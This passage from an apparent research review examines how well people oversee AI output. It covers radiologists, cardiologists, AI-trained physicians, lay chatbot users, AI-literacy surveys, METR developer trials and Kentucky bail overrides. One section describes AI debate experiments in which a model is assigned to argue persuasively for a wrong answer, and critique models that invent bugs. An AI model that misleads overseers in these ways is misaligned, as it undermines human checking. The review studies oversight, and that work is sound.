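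Qualified people can also miss problems because an AI fails to point them out. Unlike a wrong suggestion, which an expert can disagree with, a missing prompt gives her no reason to look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

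### When experience protects people

In a more recent experiment, experience gave almost complete protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast cases. Each case was a written report with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points higher or lower. Each resident saw only one version of a given case.

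Residents in their first three years chose the right next step (such as a biopsy or routine screening) in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimates were reasonable, but in only 45.3 per cent when they were wrong. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Among residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, overall accuracy fell only from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. These senior residents also noticed that something was wrong, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

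Surprisingly, these senior residents resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. One likely reason is that the residents read descriptions instead of images. If a report describes a mass that looks like cancer and the AI estimates a low risk, a reader who understands the description can see the conflict. Someone looking at a faint shadow on a mammogram first has to decide what it is, and the AI's suggestion can influence that decision. This explanation fits a review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

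Some of the junior residents' errors were not due to the AI. Even when its estimates were reasonable, they put only 44 per cent of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group. Some of them did not know enough to recognise the disease, so they had little basis for rejecting a wrong estimate. The patients did not exist, so the right answers came from agreement between two radiologists rather than from biopsies or follow-up.

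Experience can also protect people who work with images from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers gave such scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

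Here the AI marked a particular place on the scan, so an expert who recognised a normal variation in the blood vessels could dismiss the alarm. Experience therefore seems to help most when an expert can check the AI's specific output against something visible. That may be one reason experience made no difference in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, where doctors had to weigh their own impression of a recording against the AI's verdict. But both studies had so few experienced participants that one or two unusual people could have changed the result.

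### Experts who reject correct advice

Expertise may also lead people to ignore an AI that is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested five cardiologists on 200 echocardiograms, which are ultrasound recordings of the heart. Half showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Each cardiologist read every recording once with the AI's result and once without it, with a four-week break between sessions.

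The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4 per cent of them without the AI and 83.8 per cent with it, an improvement that could be due to chance. They therefore still missed about 16 in 100 severe cases that the AI had correctly flagged. Most of their mistakes involved patients whose valve had narrowed severely without the usual high pressure difference across it. The AI could have helped most in these cases, but the cardiologists' detection rate rose only from 66.4 to 71.7 per cent. They reviewed the recordings 24 per cent faster with the AI.

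Playford and colleagues write that the most experienced cardiologists' reporting habits hardly changed. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between more and less experienced readers was not statistically significant, and the discussion of habits centres on one cardiologist, more than five years past certification, who started with low accuracy and did not improve. The other four improved significantly as a group, but the researchers decided to exclude this person only after seeing the results. The AI's maker also sponsored the trial, employed one author and paid consulting fees to two others, so the researchers had an interest in blaming the doctors' habits rather than the AI.

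The cardiologists' resistance may have been more reasonable than it looks. The AI also flagged 18 recordings of moderate stenosis, so about 15 per cent of its 118 flags were wrong by the expert panel's standard. Those 18 patients had signs of heart damage, though, and may have needed attention anyway. The panel had also excluded recordings on which it could not agree. In an earlier validation on American patients, the AI found 82.2 per cent of severe cases. A cardiologist who had never used it could not have known that it would find every severe case this time.

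Consistent with the cardiologist trial, Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), however, found no correlation between dermatologists' experience and how much they gained from AI explanations. Their accuracy was higher when the AI explained its verdict on a skin lesion than when it gave only the verdict.

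An organisation choosing an overseer therefore needs to know how often each candidate wrongly overrides the AI, as well as how many of its errors she catches. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. An expert catches 80 per cent of them but overrides 5 per cent of the correct results, which leaves 4 + 49 = 53 errors. A junior colleague catches only 30 per cent but overrides 1 per cent of the correct results, which leaves 14 + 10 = 24. The junior leaves fewer errors than the expert, although both leave more than the AI alone. But the expert does less harm than the junior if an uncorrected AI error is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken override, which seems likely when the error is a missed cancer and the override leads to an unnecessary second scan.

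### Doctors with training in AI

Teaching experts how AI fails is the obvious way to improve their judgment of it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

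The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning much as in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues.

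Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the recommendations in the second group were still sound. If the physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, 90.5 per cent of their preferred diagnoses in those cases would have been right. To average 76.1 per cent overall, they would then have been right in about 62 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT's advice was wrong (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The course evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice, although they still reached the right diagnosis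 more often than not.

The trial does not show whether the training helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have been right in 62 per cent of the faulty cases too, or in only 40 per cent. A proper test would randomly assign some physicians to the course and others to wait for it, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice. It would also have to count mistaken overrides, since a course about AI's failures could lead people to reject more of its correct answers.

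No one seems to have run that test in medicine. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and describes only the Pakistani trial as evidence on whether training protects doctors. The Boston University study of warnings to students is closer to a test of AI literacy, but its results were mixed. Some medical schools are trying more practical teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's strengths and limits with an exercise using a chatbot. Such practice might help more than a lecture alone if students find out afterwards where the chatbot misled them.

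For now, the case for training overseers in the subject is stronger than the case for training them in AI. The senior radiology residents were much harder to mislead than the junior ones, although they were not randomly assigned to extra years of training and may have differed in other ways. But training a radiologist takes years and a course on AI takes 20 hours, so even a modest benefit from the course could make it worthwhile.

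### Lay people with a chatbot

Most people who use a chatbot for medical advice have neither kind of training. Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test how well such people do. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest trial of its kind. Nearly 1,300 people in Britain worked on medical scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mainly web searches.

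The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The results below come from a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, they were worse than the control group at identifying the condition.

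Participants failed to benefit from most of the models' knowledge, only partly because they didn't recognise good answers. The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often left out important information or got it wrong. In one scenario, bleeding around the brain gives a patient a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a severe headache. A participant who called it the "worst headache ever" received the correct advice to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

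A doctor would know to ask how bad the headache was and how quickly it came on. A lay person may not realise that these details matter, and if he leaves them out, he will not discover what is missing even by checking the chatbot's answer carefully. Domain expertise therefore helps a person get a good answer as well as check one. Anyone who argues that lay people gain from AI because its answers draw on more knowledge than they have must allow for this. The earlier example of a person with a legal problem depends on her getting the same answers from the AI as a tester would.

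The models also contributed to the poor results. Their replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and even when tested without users they chose the wrong course of action in over 40 per cent of cases. They are also old, and OpenAI told CNA (*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*) that it had phased out the model in the trial and that its current ones are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. A newer model that asked the right follow-up questions might close much of the gap, but a higher score on written cases would not show that it had. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, also told CNA that people might behave differently when asking about their own health instead of a made-up scenario.

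#### Lay people and doctors on the same task

The Oxford-led trial did not test doctors, so it cannot show how much expertise would have helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a Nature Medicine study by Xu and colleagues that compared people with different levels of expertise. Nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language.

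The AI's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students, who had some knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

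If both figures for lay people are in percentage points, the explanations help them on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)). Lay people can therefore be easily misled and still benefit from a reasonably good AI. But this average gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm about a harmless mole. The average benefit also doesn't help the people whose condition the AI gets wrong, and they cannot tell that they are in that group.

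In the dermatology study, both physicians and lay people deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion, and the physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw an explanation first. This supports cognitive forcing, which had no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment. The dermatology study deserves more weight because it was much larger. The two results may also be compatible, because an expert's first answer helps her resist the AI only if she trusts it enough to defend it, and some of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did not.

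### Debate between AI systems

Lay people who read a single persuasive explanation have nobody to point out its mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, a judge who could not find an error herself might still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

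Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about long stories.

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of them right. She cannot read the story, so she is in a similar position to someone who lacks expert knowledge.
2. Two language models can read the story. The researchers assign each of them one answer, so one model has to defend a wrong answer.
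3. Each model writes an argument and can quote from the story. Software marks the quotations that really appear in the text.
4. The models respond to each other over several rounds.
5. The judge picks an answer.

Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without help. A weaker language model acting as judge was right 76 per cent of the time after a debate, up from 48 per cent without one.

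Earlier experiments had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that people answered hard reading questions no better after seeing a short argument for each of two answers. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in longer exchanges. Judges who heard these debates were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for judges who heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who asks one chatbot is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

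The main doubt is whether a person kept from reading a story is a good model of a person who lacks expertise. A debater can fill a gap in the judge's reading by quoting the right passage, which the software guarantees is real, but quotations cannot give a judge the skill that comes from ten years of looking at mammograms. Results from Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges, fit this concern. Debate beat answering without help when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was a weaker model.

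Debate may therefore suit some expert tasks much better than others. Suppose the office worker with the contract question hears one AI cite three cases and its opponent produce a later ruling that overturned them. The debate has shown her the ruling she was missing, and she can look it up and read it. A patient who watches two AIs argue over a shadow on his scan has nothing comparable to look up. Even the office worker will get the wrong answer if both AIs overlook the ruling.

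A judge may also have strong opinions about the subject. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Participants' judgments were 10 per cent more accurate overall with debate than with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs but about 5 per cent for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

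### Critiques written by AI

A simpler approach is to have an AI list the flaws in an answer before a person judges it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring mistakes in AI-written code. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. A person working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone, while catching about as many real ones.

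*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a much shorter kind of critique on doctors. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgments of three models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

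This result is promising because the cues helped physicians who had already had AI training. The cues marked which recommendations to doubt, which a general course cannot do. However, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when it should be red. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial cannot establish whether the traffic light alone produced the benefit. The benchmark figure may even have been a drawback, as the advertised accuracy may have been in the heart-sound experiment.

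### Results by type of overseer

The studies in this table used different tasks and measures, so the sizes are not a ranking of overseers.

| Overseer | Study | Fault observed | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms | Dratsch and colleagues | Followed wrong suggestions | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% (inexperienced), 24.8% (moderately experienced) and 45.5% (very experienced) |
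| Breast-screening readers | Eye-tracking study in Sánchez | Missed cancers that the AI had not marked | Detection fell from 71% to 39% |
| Radiology residents | Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Juniors followed wrong risk estimates | Right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3% (juniors) and from 90.7% to 89.3% (seniors) |
| Readers of brain scans | *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Beginners accepted false alarms | Lowest suspicion ratings fell from 19 to 7 of 30 (inexperienced) and stayed at 19 (very experienced) |
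| Cardiologists | Playford and colleagues | Disregarded correct warnings | Found 83.8% of severe cases with an AI that flagged 100% |
| Physicians with 20 hours of AI training | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Followed planted errors | Scores 14 points lower after adjustment |
| AI-trained physicians with warning cues | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Relied on faulty advice, but less with cues | Scores 7.6 points higher with cues |
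| Lay people with chatbots | Bean and colleagues | Left out symptoms and missed good advice | Conditions identified: 94.9% by models alone, under 34.5% by people using them |
| Lay people with explained skin diagnoses | Xu and colleagues, in Columbia DBMI | Believed persuasive wrong explanations | Accuracy about 21% lower when the AI was wrong, 13% higher when it was right |
| Judges who could not read the story | Khan and colleagues | Could not check answers without help | Accuracy rose from 60% to 88% with debate |

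## Surveys and tests of the people who choose to use AI

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would work with AI. In ordinary life people often decide for themselves, and Peter Greene argues that those who take up AI most eagerly are the least able to judge it. A direct test would measure both how much people want to use AI and how many of its errors they catch. The closest studies measure how keen people are to use AI, how much they know about it, or how well they judge their own work with it.

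### Who wants to use AI

In the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. They also polled four groups, including LinkedIn users and business students, and between 64 and 74 per cent of each group predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with high AI literacy.

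The researchers tested people's knowledge of AI rather than asking them to rate it themselves. One test had 25 multiple-choice questions on topics such as what training data is for and whether an algorithm can give biased results even with correct data. The other had 17 questions, which the researchers used AI models to write, covering a published list of skills. To compare countries, the researchers used an index of AI talent based on factors such as AI-related job titles and coursework.

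Receptivity is how inclined people are to use AI, and researchers measured it differently across studies. In each study in this table, people with lower literacy were more receptive.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Variation in receptivity that literacy accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | 36% |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | How much of a written assignment they would leave to a chatbot | 5% |
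| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 people matched to the US population | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements from Study 1 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the published statistics as *t*²/(*t*² + *df*), where *t* measures how clearly the link stands out from chance and *df* is slightly less than the number of participants. For Study 4, this is 10.8²/(10.8² + 1,004), or about 10 per cent.

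The comparison of countries has the largest figure but is the weakest evidence about individuals. On average, agreement with the favourable statements was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score, or 3.6 points lower after adjustment for income, education and life expectancy. But the talent index counts specialists, while the survey asked the general public. People in a country with many AI engineers might be wary of AI for reasons unrelated to their own knowledge of it.

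Among individuals, lower literacy is linked to greater receptivity, but only weakly. If both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the more receptive half would score below the median on literacy in Study 4, and about 52 would in Study 5. A manager who assumed that receptive people had below-median literacy would be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time.

Careless answers could also create part of the link. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a test and land near the middle of a rating scale. In Study 3, the average for past use was only about 1.8 on a five-point scale, so that person would look like a heavy user. Tully and colleagues used attention checks for this reason. In the student study, 42 per cent failed the check, though the link remained significant when they were excluded. These checks detect people who are not reading at all, but probably miss some who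 stop trying halfway through a quiz.

### Magic, and the tasks where knowledge makes people keener

Tully and colleagues think AI appeals to people who know little about it because it seems magical to them. If an AI predicts which jokes people will find funny, for example, someone who knows about pattern-matching can see how it might do this without a sense of humour. Someone who doesn't may feel awe, as they might at a magic trick they can't explain.

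In Study 4, people with lower AI literacy agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this partly explained their preference for AI. By the published interval, the sense of magic accounts for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the link between literacy and preference. The researchers did not test whether changing people's AI literacy would change their sense of magic.

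In Study 5, people with lower literacy were keener to use AI even though they rated it as less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Their keenness therefore did not come from a high opinion of AI in general. They might still believe a particular answer that they had no means of checking, as Greene's amateur believes a bad answer because it looks expert.

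The link also depends on the task. In Study 6 it was weaker for tasks that seemed objective, and in Study 7 it reversed for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities. The researchers in Study 7 asked 1,006 people about pairs of tasks from the same field, one of which seemed to need those qualities. In news, for example, one task was writing an opinionated editorial and the other was checking facts and sources. People who answered ten more questions correctly on the 17-question test rated their preference for AI, on average, about 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale for tasks like the editorial, but about 0.8 points higher for tasks like the fact-checking.

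Much of the work that organisations want people to oversee resembles fact-checking, and the type of task may affect who volunteers to use AI. A hospital that asks for volunteers to try an AI scan reader may attract its better-informed staff, while a newspaper that asks who would like AI to write opinion pieces may attract its worse-informed staff.

Tully and colleagues, writing for marketers, suggest that companies promote "an aura of magic" to customers with low AI literacy, but they also ask companies not to exploit those customers. A chatbot company that took this advice would be recruiting overseers who know little about how its product works. The researchers also warn that explaining AI to people may make it less appealing, which is a drawback for a seller but could be an advantage for a hospital choosing overseers.

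All this concerns AI literacy, but Greene's complaint is mostly about domain expertise. The closest evidence comes from Study 3, which included 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature. People who did worse on these also reported using AI more (a correlation of −0.24). But general knowledge is not the same as job expertise, and an accountant who knows no biology may be excellent at checking accounts.

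### People who overrate their results

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied how well people judge work they have done with AI. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. The participants then estimated how many they had solved. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the study in 2025, together with a second experiment.

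| | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Unaided people in an earlier study | 9.5 |
| Participants' guess at their own score without ChatGPT | 11.6 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 |
| Participants' guess at their own score with ChatGPT | 16.5 |
| Participants' guess at ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 |

ChatGPT helped the participants, but they overestimated their results by about 3.5 problems. They overestimated ChatGPT's score by slightly more, so overrating the tool may explain much of their mistake. They also seem to have slightly overestimated their unaided ability, if they resembled the people in the earlier study.

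In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated their own AI literacy in three areas: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Only technical understanding went with greater overestimation of their performance, and the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. The other two correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence, which is a broader claim than this experiment supports.

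The same experiment also tested something more relevant to oversight: whether participants could tell when they were wrong. They rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from a typical participant, the chance that she had been more confident in the right one was only about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. People who rated their AI literacy highly were no better than anyone else at telling which of their answers were wrong, and they solved no more problems.

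Unaided people often show the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled overestimate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues concluded from a statistical model that the effect disappears when people use AI. The lowest-scoring group still overestimated their results by more than the highest-scoring group (4.5 problems versus 1.7), but the researchers attribute this pattern to a general optimism that both groups shared.

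In the second experiment, 452 people worked with or without ChatGPT and earned a bonus if they estimated their score correctly. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the people with ChatGPT still overestimated their results. Part of the reason may be that, as Aalto University reports, most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question and often pasted in the problem and accepted the solution.

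### How both findings can hold

One study links low AI literacy to enthusiasm for AI, and the other links high AI literacy to overconfidence. The findings are compatible because wanting to use AI is different from misjudging one's work with it. A manager therefore can't find out who would catch an AI's errors just by asking for volunteers or asking who understands AI. The first question may turn up an eager novice, and the second may turn up someone who can explain how a language model works but is too confident that she would notice its mistakes.

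The studies also measured literacy differently. Tully and colleagues gave people a test, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate themselves, and someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may also overrate her logic score. Self-ratings can be very inaccurate. Researchers at Monash University built a test of how well students use generative AI, and The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that students overestimated their ability.

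Both studies may therefore partly describe the same people, who know little about AI, think they know a lot, and are keen to use it. Neither study can confirm this, because neither gave the same people both a knowledge test and a self-rating. Participants in the AI group of the logic experiments also had to use ChatGPT, so they were not a sample of enthusiasts.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

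Experts can also misjudge whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers, who were working on open-source software they knew well. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

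The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have replaced. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The gap between the time developers believed they saved and the time measured may outlast the slowdown. It also complicates the earlier argument that people who skip checking should be keener on AI because they save more time, which assumes people can tell how much time they save.

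METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep reluctant developers.

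Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand but only 2 with AI. The full list takes 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45 per cent. If he leaves the two long tasks out of the trial because he would hate to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving.

The developers with the highest hopes for AI are the most likely to refuse to join a trial that sometimes requires them to work without it, so the trial cannot test whether their hopes are justified. They may be right about the time they save, but a developer who will no longer work without AI also risks losing skills.

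In spring 2026, METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI (METR, 2026). The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times as much. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as an elaborate dashboard for a minor project.

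METR doubts the size of these gains. Its own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

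These surveys and tests don't measure oversight, since a programmer can misjudge how long a task took and still find every bug in the AI's code. But employers should not rely on their staff's opinion of whether an AI tool is working, even when the staff are experts.

### What workers report

Greene also assumes that people choose AI freely, which is less true than it was. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that Shopify made AI use a baseline expectation of all its staff. Someone who uses AI because her employer requires it is not an enthusiast, so Greene's reason for distrusting her judgment does not apply. But the requirement doesn't show that she can supervise the tool.

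Large surveys suggest that many people use AI without much faith in it. According to *IACDM* (2026), which proposes a method for building software with AI, 84 per cent of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers had adopted AI tools, but only 3 per cent had high trust in their accuracy. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries, and Fortune reports that their regular use of AI rose by 13 per cent in 2025 while their confidence in its usefulness fell by 18 per cent. Low trust is not evidence of careful checking, however, because a developer can distrust a tool and still accept its code to meet a deadline.

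The heaviest users are more positive. Platformer reported on a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92 per cent of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. That could be true if daily users are a minority, but the METR trial is a reason not to rely on their own assessments.

People may also misreport how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use AI on 33 per cent of simple tasks, but people who had the option used it on 47 per cent. The figures were 20 and 38 per cent on the easiest versions. Some of these tasks were as simple as adding 27 and 56, and the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. If people use AI this readily without noticing, a survey that asks how often they use it unchecked will probably underestimate the frequency.

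METR asked its respondents how they review AI's work and what they allow it to do without permission, but it has not yet analysed the answers. Those answers will show only what people say they do. None of these workplace surveys tested whether respondents would notice faulty AI output.

An experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), comes closer. The researchers asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and offered advice from an AI they had chosen because it usually got such questions wrong. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27 per cent without AI to 9 per cent with it, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. People admitted that they didn't know 44 per cent of the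 time without AI, but only 3 per cent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 3 per cent figure only to 8 per cent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

The questions made wrong answers unusually hard to spot, because someone who has forgotten a film cannot tell whether an answer about it is right. If the AI had usually been right, accepting its answers would have raised the participants' scores. Still, people accept bad reasoning as well as bad facts. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted an AI's faulty reasoning 73 per cent of the time and overruled it 20 per cent of the time. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a possible explanation: fluent answers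 remove, especially for novices, the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check.

These experiments measured whether people accept errors but did not compare people who had chosen to use AI at work with people who had avoided it. A workplace survey could make that comparison by showing every respondent a few AI answers from their own line of work, some wrong, and asking which ones they would use.

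## Records of human review in courts, public agencies, clinics and software work

Courts, public agencies, hospitals and software companies hold records of what people did with an AI system's output when the consequences were real. These records often omit the right answer, so a researcher can count the overrides but can't tell which were mistakes.

The count still puts a ceiling on how many errors the reviewers caught. In the earlier notation, with *e* for the error rate, *d* for the share of errors corrected and *f* for the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden, the share of all outputs that reviewers override is

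*R* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*,

so *d* cannot be more than *R*/*e*. If a tool is wrong 40 per cent of the time and its reviewers override 10 per cent of its outputs, they have corrected at most a quarter of its errors. But if the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and they override 3 per cent, they may have caught every error or none. A low override rate is therefore damning only if the system is wrong more often than people override it.

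### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky became much more lenient when the state recommended leniency, but they still rejected the recommendation more than half the time. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer telephoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a points checklist much simpler than a modern AI model. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. A total of up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, and judges heard the level but not the total.

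In June 2011, the legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could override this by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90 per cent of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had previously required no money in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright estimates in a 2024 draft that the change raised the share of qualifying defendants released without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31 to roughly 46 per cent, so judges still overrode about 54 per cent of the recommendations.

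The checklist only ranked defendants by risk, and the legislature decided where to draw the line, so the 54 per cent figure is not the checklist's error rate. Albright calculates that a line matching the judges' existing practice would have fallen at 4 points instead of 14. With that line, the judges could have made the same decisions and overridden far fewer recommendations.

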